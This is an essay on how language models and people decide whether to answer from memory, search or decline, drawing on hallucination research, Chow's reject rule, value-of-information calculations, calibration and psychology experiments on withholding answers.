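# Answering from Memory, Searching or Declining: How Language Models and People Handle Questions They Cannot Answer

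## The choice between answering, searching and declining

When people or language models have no ready answer to a question, they can try to work it out from memory, look it up, or decline to answer. Psychologists have studied parts of this choice in people since the 1960s. Developers of AI assistants have to decide when an assistant should do each, because one that always answers will sometimes state falsehoods, and one that searches or declines too readily wastes its users' time.

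In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three assistants "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek's assistant answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and Claude's does not match the initials. The paper's note on method seems to be missing a "not", but it probably means that the assistants either chose not to search the web or were unable to.

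In genomics, PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) developed in *Building pangenome graphs* to represent the variation among many genomes in a single graph. In British film and television, it stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership organisation that uses the abbreviation on its website.

A careful person could handle the question in several ways. A genomics researcher would recall the software at once. Someone new to the letters might guess that the final GB stands for "Great Britain", which would be half of the right answer at a film studio. A web search could turn up both expansions, but the person still wouldn't know which one the asker meant, so they might ask where the letters came up. Or they might just say that they don't know. Kalai and colleagues would expect a reliable human assistant to give one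 of these last two replies.

### How a model answers from memory

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word (a "token"), that might come next. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of student notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes how developers turn this function into a chatbot. In pretraining, they adjust its numerical weights until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. Software then generates a reply by running the model repeatedly, adding each new token to the text before predicting the next. Post-training changes these replies, partly so that the model expresses uncertainty where it should.

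The weights are all that the model keeps of its training text. Its parametric memory is what it can produce from those weights alone, without being given a document.

Whatever the question, a language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one. The model has no equivalent of the empty result that a database would return if it had no record of PGGB. It generates "I don't know" the same way it generates any other text, and tends to do so only where training has made those words more likely than the opening of a plausible answer.

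The fluency of false answers needs a separate explanation. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, traces it to patterns in the training text. Spelling and matching brackets follow rules, so errors there disappear as models grow, but arbitrary facts follow no rule. OpenAI compares this to an image classifier, which can learn to tell cats from dogs if given enough labelled photographs but could not learn to tell a pet's birthday from its picture, however many it was given. Acronyms combine rules with arbitrary facts. Their expansions have a regular form, usually one capitalised word per letter, but the words themselves are close to arbitrary, so a model that has learned only the form will produce something like "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth".

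Kalai and colleagues turn the point into a theorem. Use any model's own probabilities as a test of truth: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and call it an error otherwise. Run the test on an even mixture of true statements and randomly chosen false ones. Then

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate of the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

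Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass the test and the total probability the training text gives them. Both corrections are usually small. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The remaining term is the test's error rate, which must be high for birthdays that never appeared in the training text, because nothing distinguishes the true date from the others.

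The paper also derives a rule of thumb from this. The rate of false answers on arbitrary facts should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The rule rests on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed from the share of things seen in it only once. Country capitals occur many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

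The result applies to models straight out of pretraining, in a simplified setting with error-free text. It does not limit what post-training can achieve. Horokh and Rizzo point out that a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood. OpenAI also rejects the idea that such errors are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say these errors persist largely because tests mark "I don't know" as wrong.

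Permission to decline does not always help either. In an earlier preprint, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only "if you know". Over three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Recall and reasoning from memory

Recall is producing a stored fact directly. Reasoning from memory is the slower process of using other remembered things to try to reach a fact that does not come directly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example that thinking through Australia's major cities, and then the idea of purpose-built capitals, may help to identify Canberra as the capital. Many current models can write out such intermediate text, often called a reasoning trace or "thinking", before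 they answer.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from that reasoning trace, removed the statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. It answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. This suggests that the list of earlier kings, rather than extra computation alone, led to the correct answer in this case.

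It is hard to tell from outside whether the model inferred the tenth king or whether the other nine names merely made his easier to produce. Either way, the risk is that some of the clues the model supplies itself are false. On one set of questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that 71.1% of final answers were right when every checkable fact in the trace was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

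### What happens in a search call

In the same experiments, the traces often contained plans to search the web, although the researchers had disabled search. A model can easily write such a plan, but it needs external software to carry it out. Asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, the model restated the question, planned a search it could not run, and then gave the correct year from memory.

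Typically, the developer gives the model a search tool and sets a format for requests. To search, the model writes a query in that format instead of an answer. The surrounding program detects the query, pauses the model, and sends the query to a search engine or a document store. It then adds the results to the model's context, the text the model uses to predict what comes next. The model then continues writing, producing either an answer or another query.

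Searching doesn't change the model's weights. Like the list of kings, the search results influence the reply because they come before it in the text, but they come from outside the model and can contain facts that weren't in its training data. They can also be wrong or irrelevant, and the model can misreport an accurate page. How useful a search is depends largely on findability, which is how likely the search is to turn up the correct answer. Findability is high for PGGB and close to zero for the contents of a private diary.

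When a model can choose whether to search, it makes that choice through the same next-token prediction that produces the rest of its output. A model that assigns high probability to a false expansion of PGGB may therefore answer immediately, without writing the query that would have corrected it.

### Three kinds of not knowing

"The model doesn't know" can describe quite different situations, and an option that rescues one may be useless in another.

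A model may fail to answer a question because it never learned the fact or because it cannot recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two possibilities in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by questioning 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when shown the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four separate questions about it correctly, two in each direction. One of their examples is the first Oasis concert, at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about the band but fail to name the band when asked about the club.

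By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They still failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking. The standard is strict, because failing in one direction is enough to disqualify a fact. Developers probably favour Wikipedia when they assemble training text, so a date that appeared once in a local obituary is much less likely to be in the weights than these percentages suggest.

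For the Oasis question, more thinking is a reasonable first step. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but that the models could not recall directly. It recovered at most a fifth of the facts that showed no sign of being encoded, and Calderon and colleagues warn that relying on such answers may encourage fabrication. That leaves searching or declining for the obituary date. But a model can give an equally fluent wrong answer in both cases, so the wording alone does not show whether the model lacks the fact or failed to recall it.

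A model's answer can be out of date because the fact changed after training. The Production Guild of Great Britain announces on its website that the Duke of Edinburgh has become its first royal patron. A model trained on text from before the appointment could have learned, correctly at the time, that the guild had no royal patron, and accurate recall would now give an outdated answer. Thinking harder about the old facts does not produce the new one, though it may lead the model to consider that patrons change and that its information could be stale. Only a search, or a user who supplies the news, can provide the new fact. Without either, a model can give the old answer with a date attached. Calderon and colleagues deliberately left out facts that change over time, so their percentages do not cover this situation.

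**The question is unanswerable.** A question may have no correct direct answer for several reasons. The information may not be available to anyone who looks, as with the unlisted birthdays that Kalai and colleagues mention. A search then finds nothing or, worse, the birthday of someone else with the same name. The premise may be false. "When did Sydney stop being the capital of Australia?" has no right date because Sydney was never the national capital, and correcting the asker takes only ordinary recall. Or the question may omit a necessary detail, as "What does PGGB stand for?" does when nobody has said whether the subject is films or genomes. Asking which subject they meant can settle this when more searching cannot.

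### Milder forms of each option

Most replies don't have to be either a flat answer or a flat refusal. A vaguer answer, such as "a British film industry body" instead of a full name, gives less detail but is harder to get wrong. A hedged answer keeps the detail and expresses doubt, as in "possibly the Production Guild of Great Britain, but I'm not certain". Researchers find both awkward to grade. Kalai and colleagues complain that most tests give no credit for replies that express uncertainty, leave out doubtful details or ask for clarification. Calderon and colleagues used a separate label for answers that were correct at a different level of detail, and excluded them from the score.

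A clarifying question makes the user send another message, which is reasonable for initials like PGGB but irritating when the context already makes the meaning plain. A model that offers to search ("I don't recognise those initials; shall I look them up?") declines to answer for the moment and lets the user decide whether the answer is worth the wait.

Some ways of declining are more informative than others. A bare "I don't know" leaves the asker unsure whether to try elsewhere. "I don't know, but the guild's website should have the answer" directs them to a source, and "I searched and found no public record" warns them that another search may be wasted effort.

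## When each option is worth taking

### The answer threshold

Declining makes sense only if a wrong answer costs something. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth, on average,

p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L

This beats declining when

p > L/(1 + L)

The fraction on the right is the answer threshold. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains (L = 1), the threshold is 0.5, so any answer that is more likely right than wrong is worth giving. At L = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and at L = 9 it is 0.9.

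Examiners can create the same incentive by giving credit for blanks. Kalai and colleagues show that 75% credit for declining, with nothing for a wrong answer, is equivalent to L = 3. India's JEE exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used one method or the other, according to OpenAI's 2025 preprint. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

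The rule comes from pattern recognition. C. K. Chow began publishing on it in 1957, for character-reading machines that could reject a doubtful character instead of guessing. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best possible tradeoff between errors and rejections. Chow's rule is usually stated with a penalty of 1 for an error, 0 for a correct reading and r for a rejection. The machine should name a character only if its best guess has a probability above 1 − r. Setting r = 1/(1 + L) gives the threshold above.

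The rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if r = 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8. The decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so L = 0 and the threshold is 0. An answer is then worth p and declining is worth 0, so answering is never worse than declining and is better whenever the answer has any chance of being right.

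Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if the grader will mark some reply as correct and always gives zero for declining, declining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. OpenAI's preprint adds that this also applies to models that can search, because the grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing convincing.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of two OpenAI models they ran on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three columns of figures below are their results, and the scores, in points per 100 questions, are calculated from them.

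| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer carried a penalty (L) above about 0.08, GPT-5-mini would score higher. At L = 1, a model that declined every question would outscore both, because even GPT-5-mini got fewer than half of its attempted answers right. The prompts mentioned no penalty, so these scores don't show how either model would behave if told about one.

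Another approach is to report both coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), GPT-5-mini has 37% coverage and 57% risk, while o4-mini has 97% coverage and 79% risk. These two numbers show more than accuracy does, but anyone choosing between the models still needs some idea of L.

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions might still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, so tests that reward guessing can lead to models that guess. Kalai and colleagues make a good case that this incentive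 exists, but they don't measure how many false answers would disappear if the tests changed.

### Adding search

The extension to search that follows is the author's own calculation and not a published result.

Suppose that a search costs c points in time, money or irritation, and that an answer given after it has probability s of being right. If an answer must follow the search, searching is worth

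s(1 + L) − L − c

Answering from memory is worth p(1 + L) − L, so it beats searching only when

p > s − c/(1 + L)

The values L = 3, c = 0.1 and s = 0.95 might describe a well-documented fact with serious consequences for getting it wrong. At p = 0.6, answering from memory is worth −0.6, declining 0 and searching 0.70. Answering from memory is the best option only when p is above 0.925, compared with 0.75 when there is no search tool. Someone who is 80% sure should therefore answer from memory in a closed-book exam but look the fact up when they can search.

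The cost of searching, c, matters less as the stakes rise, because the formula divides it by 1 + L. With the same c and s, answering from memory is better than searching if the probability that the remembered answer is correct is above 0.85 when L = 0, or above 0.94 when L = 9.

This is a small case of what decision theorists call the value of information. Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* credits the theory to the Stanford professor Ronald Howard in 1966 and illustrates it with a 10% chance of heavy rain that would ruin a $500 suit. Going without an umbrella means an expected loss of $50, so buying one is better if it costs, say, $20. With a perfect forecast, the buyer would spend the $20 only on the one day in ten when it rained, or $2 on average. The forecast is worth up to $18, the difference in expected cost between the best plan without it and the best plan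 with it.

In the search example, declining is the best option without a search at p = 0.6, and it scores 0 points. Searching scores 0.80 before any deduction for the search itself, so it is worth a deduction of up to 0.80. At p = 0.9, answering from memory already scores 0.6, so the same search is worth a deduction of only up to 0.20. A search that could not change or improve the reply adds nothing, so someone who knows the capital of Australia would usually waste time by looking it up.

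### Searches that fail

A web search can return nothing useful or something false, so Howard's clairvoyant forecast is a poor model of it. Decision analysts have a separate calculation for imperfect information. An example in *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois engineering course, involves an economist who predicts "up" in 80% of rising markets but also in 15% of flat ones. Before acting on an "up" forecast, an investor has to use this record to work out how likely a rise is. Someone using a search result similarly has to allow for the chance that it is wrong.

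Suppose findability is poor, with s = 0.5, and L = 3 and c = 0.1 as before. If the searcher must answer after searching, searching is worth −1.1, much worse than declining straight away. But if the searcher always recognises a failed search and declines after it, half of the searches score 1 point and the other half score 0. After subtracting c, searching is worth 0.4. The gain of 1.5 points comes entirely from recognising failed searches, since the search engine is no better than before.

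Most searchers will fall somewhere between these extremes. If the searcher notices a share q of its failures, searching is worth

s − L(1 − s)(1 − q) − c

With the figures above, this is positive only when q is more than about 0.73, so a searcher that misses more than about a quarter of its failures would do better to decline without searching. Being too suspicious of results also lowers the value. If the searcher recognises every failure but throws away a fifth of its correct results, the value falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

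Choosing well therefore requires estimating both how likely one's remembered answer is to be right (p) and how likely a search is to find the answer (s). At p = 0.6, it is best to search when s = 0.95, but to decline when s = 0.5 and the searcher can't tell whether the search succeeded. For an unlisted birthday, s is close to 0. A searcher that finds nothing and says so loses only the 0.1 deducted for searching, while one that reports a namesake's birthday loses 3.1.

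### Calibration and resolution

These calculations treat p and s as known, but a person or a model has only estimates of them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate.

An estimate can have poor calibration or poor resolution. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. With perfect calibration, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Resolution is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions a weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the forecasts don't help anyone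 decide when to carry an umbrella.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara each attempt the same 100 questions and would each get 60 right if they answered them all.

- Ann says she is 60% sure of every answer. She is calibrated but has no resolution.
- Ben says he is 90% sure of 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% sure of the other 50, of which 15 are right. He is calibrated and has good resolution.
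- Cara sorts her answers exactly as Ben does but says she is 99% sure of the better half and 80% sure of the worse half. Her resolution matches Ben's, but she is badly overconfident.

With L = 3, each should answer only when more than 75% sure. Ann declines everything and scores 0. Ben answers 50 questions and scores 45 − 15 = 30. Cara answers all 100 and scores 60 − 120 = −60.

Cara's problem is easier to fix than Ann's. Anyone with a record of Cara's past answers could learn to read her "99%" as 90% and her "80%" as 30%, and her score would then match Ben's. Kalai and Vempala note that simple procedures like this can calibrate any predictor after the fact. Relabelling can't help Ann because she gives every answer the same number, so she needs some other sign of which answers are good.

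A model can have a low calibration error and still give many false answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence, so its calibration error is zero. To avoid giving false answers, it would also have to act on its confidence, which here means declining every question.

### Which facts pretraining leaves uncertain

Kalai and colleagues' theorem about pretraining, which relates the rate of false output to the error rate on a true-or-false test, also depends on calibration. In the theorem, a model is calibrated if, roughly, the statements it generates with a given probability appear that often, on average, in real text. This differs from the calibration of Ann, Ben and Cara, who were judging their own answers.

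The theorem needs only a weak form of this, at a single cut-off, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that pretraining produces it. Training penalises a model for giving real text a low probability. If the statements above the cut-off took up too much or too little of the model's total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty. Training that had settled would already have made such an easy improvement.

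The proof for one-off facts, in the Kalai and colleagues supplement, relies on a neat trick. If someone's birthday is missing from the training text, training cannot depend on it, so one can pretend that the date gets drawn at random after training has finished. Whatever probabilities the model gives to dates, a test based on them must then be wrong half the time, on average, on an even mixture of true dates and random false ones. The theorem doubles that half, which makes the bound roughly the share of answers missing from the training sample, and Turing's method estimates that share. In full, with at least 99% probability,

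rate of false output ≥ share of one-off facts − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the mismatch at the cut-off. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about 0.005. The term containing N is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion, so the bound is useful only when the training set is large.

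The supplement also shows that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this. Its example is a model that memorises every answer in the training text. For other questions, the model says "I don't know" exactly as often as real text does and otherwise guesses at random. This helps to explain why adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A model can copy how often people decline without learning to decline when it doesn't know the answer itself.

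The proof assumes error-free training text, test questions drawn from the same source as the training questions, and answers that are random and unrelated to one another. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains mistakes or the test questions come from a different source. When answers are related, a model that can infer a missing fact from others may make fewer errors than the bound implies.

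False answers can have causes other than scarcity. Kalai and Vempala suggest that half of all posts about what somebody ate for lunch might occur only once in the training data, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described. But titles of books and articles usually appear many times, on publishers' sites, CVs and indexes, so the bound doesn't explain why models have often invented them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

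Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training text will very probably produce false ones. Poor calibration alone does not prevent this, even though the bound subtracts miscalibration, and neither does more training text alone. However, the framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for facts like someone's birthday or what they ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

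Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between one-off facts and false statements directly. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 samples of facts about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and deliberately worsened their calibration by repeating some of the examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40%. Two GPT-2 models improved by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came early; late repetition made them worse. The film results support the link with one-off facts, but the effect of repetition in the biography tests varied too much between models to predict what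 it would do in a large current model.

Pretraining leaves p low for details that appear in few places in the training data, but it doesn't set a threshold for answering. Developers have to add one later, which means choosing a value for L, even if they never state it.

### Who should set the penalty

Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing a weight limit for a lift does more harm than inventing an acronym, and that overstating a lift's limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student to study. No single penalty L for wrong answers suits all these cases. Under the "net score", which Anthropic has used to evaluate its models, every wrong answer loses 1 point, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 0.5, whatever the question.

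Chow's rule can accommodate different stakes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the penalty for declining, and therefore the threshold, varies from case to case. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that the penalties are usually unknown in practice, and describes methods that instead limit how often a system may decline. A developer could, for example, have an assistant decline the 10% of questions on which it is least confident. The developer wouldn't have to choose L, but the resulting cut-off would still imply a value for it. If the cut-off fell at 40% confidence, the developer would be treating a wrong answer as two-thirds as bad as a right one is good.

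Users who ask the same question can also need different thresholds. Suppose a developer sets L = 3. For someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz, L might be 0.5, so an answer with p = 0.6 would be worth 0.4 points, but the assistant declines to give it. For someone checking a drug dose, L might be 9, so an answer with p = 0.8 would be worth −1.0 points, but the assistant gives it anyway.

One solution is to let the user set the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question when testing models, and have tried this with four models, but they acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold in ordinary prompts. Most people would probably struggle to choose one. An assistant can instead give a probability with its answer and let each user decide whether it is high enough. This works only if the assistant is well calibrated and the user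 takes the probability into account.

Letting users choose is also less attractive when they don't bear the consequences of a mistake. A building manager in a hurry might accept a doubtful weight limit for a lift that other people will ride in. Developers have good reason to set a minimum L for questions like this, which users can raise but not go below, and to let users lower L for the pub quiz.

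## How people decide between answering and saying "I don't know"

When people are unsure of an answer, they can rely only on their feeling of confidence to decide whether to give it. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) proposed a model of this decision and tested it on University of Haifa students. Later researchers have used the model widely, and some have disputed parts of it.

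### From a remembered answer to a reported one

Koriat and Goldsmith divide the process into four steps:

1. The person searches memory and settles on a best candidate, the answer that seems most likely to be right.
2. They assess the probability that this candidate is right, which psychologists call monitoring.
3. They set a criterion, the lowest probability at which they are willing to answer, according to what a right answer would gain and a wrong one would cost.
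4. They volunteer the candidate if its assessed probability reaches the criterion, and withhold it otherwise. Setting the criterion and acting on it make up what psychologists call control.

Someone asked to name the first emperor of Rome might think of Augustus and feel 70% sure. They would answer "Augustus" if their criterion were 0.5, but would say they didn't remember if it were 0.9. For someone with perfect calibration, the best criterion is the answer threshold, L/(1 + L). The model doesn't explain where the feeling of confidence comes from or how people adjust the criterion.

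Koriat and Goldsmith score the result in two ways. Accuracy is the share of given answers that are right, and quantity is the share of all questions answered correctly. Suppose five people were present at a crime and a witness names three of them. Quantity is 60% and accuracy is 100%. If the witness adds the name of someone who wasn't there, quantity stays the same but accuracy falls to 75%. In tests of language models, "accuracy" means what psychologists call quantity.

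When a test requires an answer to every question, accuracy and quantity scores are identical. When people can withhold answers, raising the criterion, the confidence they require before answering, usually improves accuracy but lowers quantity. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a perfectly calibrated person whose confidence is spread evenly over eleven levels from 0 to 100%. When required to answer everything, this person gets half of the answers right. A criterion of 0.5 raises accuracy to 75% and lowers quantity to 41%, while a criterion of 0.9 raises accuracy to 95% and lowers quantity to 17%. Quantity falls slowly at first because the first answers withheld are mostly wrong, then faster as the person withholds answers that are mostly right. Someone who could perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones would lose no quantity.

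### What students did when they could withhold answers

Koriat and Goldsmith had seen this pattern in earlier experiments. When the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one, the option to withhold answers raised accuracy by 19 percentage points and lowered quantity by only 3, a drop that could have been due to chance. Other participants stood to lose all their winnings for a single wrong answer. Their accuracy was another 15 points higher, but their quantity was 13 points lower. A quarter of them made no errors.

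The 1996 experiments examined what happens between remembering an answer and giving it. In the first, 71 students took a test of 60 general-knowledge questions, in either an open-ended or a five-option multiple-choice format. They first answered every question, guessing if necessary, and rated the probability that each answer was right. They then took the same test again but could skip questions. A right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost one shekel in the moderate condition and ten in the strong condition. To maximize their expected winnings, students therefore had to answer only when the probability of being right was above 0.5 in the moderate condition and 0.91 in the strong condition.

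On the open questions, students got 46.7% right when they had to answer. When they could skip, accuracy was 76.4% and quantity was 38.0% under the moderate penalty, while accuracy was 88.1% under the strong one. The students who faced the strong penalty already knew more. After adjusting for this and combining both kinds of question, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the stronger penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and reduced quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%. Only 1.1% of answers changed between the two rounds, so the students improved their accuracy by leaving answers out rather than by remembering better.

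The students' confidence was a good guide to which answers to leave out. When a student gave a right and a wrong open answer different ratings, the right one had the higher rating more than nine times in ten. Students followed these ratings even more closely than the ratings' reliability justified. For each student, Koriat and Goldsmith found the confidence cut-off that reproduced the most decisions to answer or skip. These cut-offs averaged 0.61 under the moderate penalty and 0.84 under the strong one, and they reproduced 92% of the decisions. Students therefore set a higher cut-off under the strong penalty, but the difference was smaller than the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.91 would require.

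### When confidence is misleading

A second experiment tested what happens when monitoring is poor. Thirty students answered 90 open questions, of which 30 were ordinary, 30 were so hard that they seldom brought any answer to mind, and 30 were deceptive, meaning that they tended to bring a wrong answer to mind. For example, many people confidently name Sydney as the capital of Australia, or Mozart or Beethoven as the composer of Schubert's "Unfinished Symphony". Students again earned a shekel for each right answer and lost a shekel for each wrong one.

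On the deceptive questions, the students' confidence averaged 32%, but only 12% of their answers were right, and confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On the ordinary questions, confidence averaged 31% and 28% of answers were right. The students still relied on confidence to decide whether to answer both kinds of question, and used similar criteria (0.63 for deceptive questions and 0.68 for ordinary ones).

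| Questions | Right when students had to answer | Accuracy when they could skip | Quantity when they could skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9% | 75.0% | 22.3% |
| Ordinary and very hard, mixed | 11.2% | 63.0% | 8.6% |
| Deceptive | 11.8% | 21.0% | 7.6% |

Being allowed to say "I don't know" helps little when people feel sure of a wrong answer. The mixed set is the fairer comparison with the deceptive questions, because the students knew similarly few answers in both. Skipping raised accuracy more than fivefold on the mixed set, but on the deceptive questions accuracy was still far below the 50% needed to break even.

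### Higham's signal-detection account

In *No Special K!* (2007), the psychologist Philip Higham tested the same kind of decision with questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Students lost either 0.25 or 4 points for a wrong answer, so the answer thresholds were 0.2 and 0.8. With five options, a blind guess under the smaller penalty scores 0 on average. In the first experiment, students went back and gave their best guesses to the questions they had skipped. In the second, they answered every question on a computer and marked each answer "go for points" or "guess", and answers marked "guess" counted as skipped.

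Higham analysed the results with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well an observer tells a signal from background noise. Here the signal is the student's own right answers, and the noise is the student's own wrong ones. The hit rate is the share of right answers on which the student goes for points, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers on which they do so. Resolution is then

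d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A student who goes for points on 73.4% of right answers and 26.6% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.25.

Higham challenged the traditional reason for penalising errors in exams, which assumes that students either know an answer or guess blindly. If this were true, the hit rate would rise in a straight line with the false-alarm rate as students became more willing to answer. Higham's confidence data better fitted the curve that results when confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. Partial knowledge therefore comes in degrees, and a student who skips a question when unsure may be giving up an answer that is more likely right than wrong.

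Higham also criticised the way Koriat and Goldsmith measure the criterion, because it depends on the numbers students use to describe their confidence. Suppose a student at first answers only when at least "70%" sure, and after feedback answers when at least "50%" sure. Koriat and Goldsmith's method records a lower criterion, but the student may just be using a lower number for the same feeling. Higham thought this had happened to students who received feedback in his own experiment.

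*Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?* (Goldsmith, 2011) replied that feedback could actually have made the students less confident, and that they then lowered their criterion to keep answering a reasonable number of questions. Goldsmith admits that the confidence scores needed to test this are not available. He also argues that Higham's method has a more serious weakness. A witness who hears false details may become more confident in wrong answers and so volunteer more of them. Higham's measure of the criterion would record this as a greater willingness to take risks, although only the witness's confidence has changed. Goldsmith is persuasive on this point, since many standard ways of producing memory errors in the laboratory work by making people confident in wrong answers. The distinction also matters in practice, because overconfident people need to learn how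 often they are wrong, while people who take too many risks need to know the consequences of their errors.

### Too cautious or too bold

Higham's method can also show how many questions a student should skip. Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013), in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, describe a calculation that amounts to

score per question = f × hit rate − L(1 − f) × false-alarm rate

where f is the share of questions the student would get right by answering them all. Take L = 1 and a d′ of 1.25. If f is 0.5, the best plan is to skip half of the questions, which scores 0.23 per question, compared with 0 for answering everything. If f is 0.85, the student should skip only 5%, and the score rises from 0.70 to just 0.72.

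Higham and Arnold applied the method to three exams in an introductory psychology course. On average, students skipped 25% of the questions when 10% would have been best, and they were about as cautious on the third exam as on the first. The exams gave a quarter of a point for a right answer marked as a guess, which may have encouraged some of this caution, but Higham had found similar results without the bonus. In three later laboratory experiments, Arnold and colleagues told participants how many answers they should have marked as guesses and asked them to re-sort their answers, which improved their scores. In the third experiment, the advice from one test also improved scores on the next, so people can learn to set a better criterion if someone tells them how far off they were.

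Other students have answered too readily. In *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) used the open questions from the first 1996 experiment to compare the eight students with the best resolution with the eight with the worst. Under the moderate penalty, both groups answered too readily and lost 3 and 6 points. When the penalty was ten times as large, the better group was slightly too cautious and lost 5 points. The worse group would have done best to answer only when certain, but they used an average criterion of 0.57 and lost 29 points. Each group included students from both penalty conditions, so these averages come from only a few people. Even so, the underlying problem is likely to be common. Overconfident people, like Cara in the earlier example, can't tell from their own confidence that they need a stricter criterion.

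### Giving a vaguer answer

People can also choose how precisely to answer. Psychologists call an answer's level of precision its grain size, so "in the 1990s" has a coarser grain than "in 1994". Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the 1996 model to this choice and presented preliminary evidence that people weigh accuracy against informativeness when choosing a grain size.

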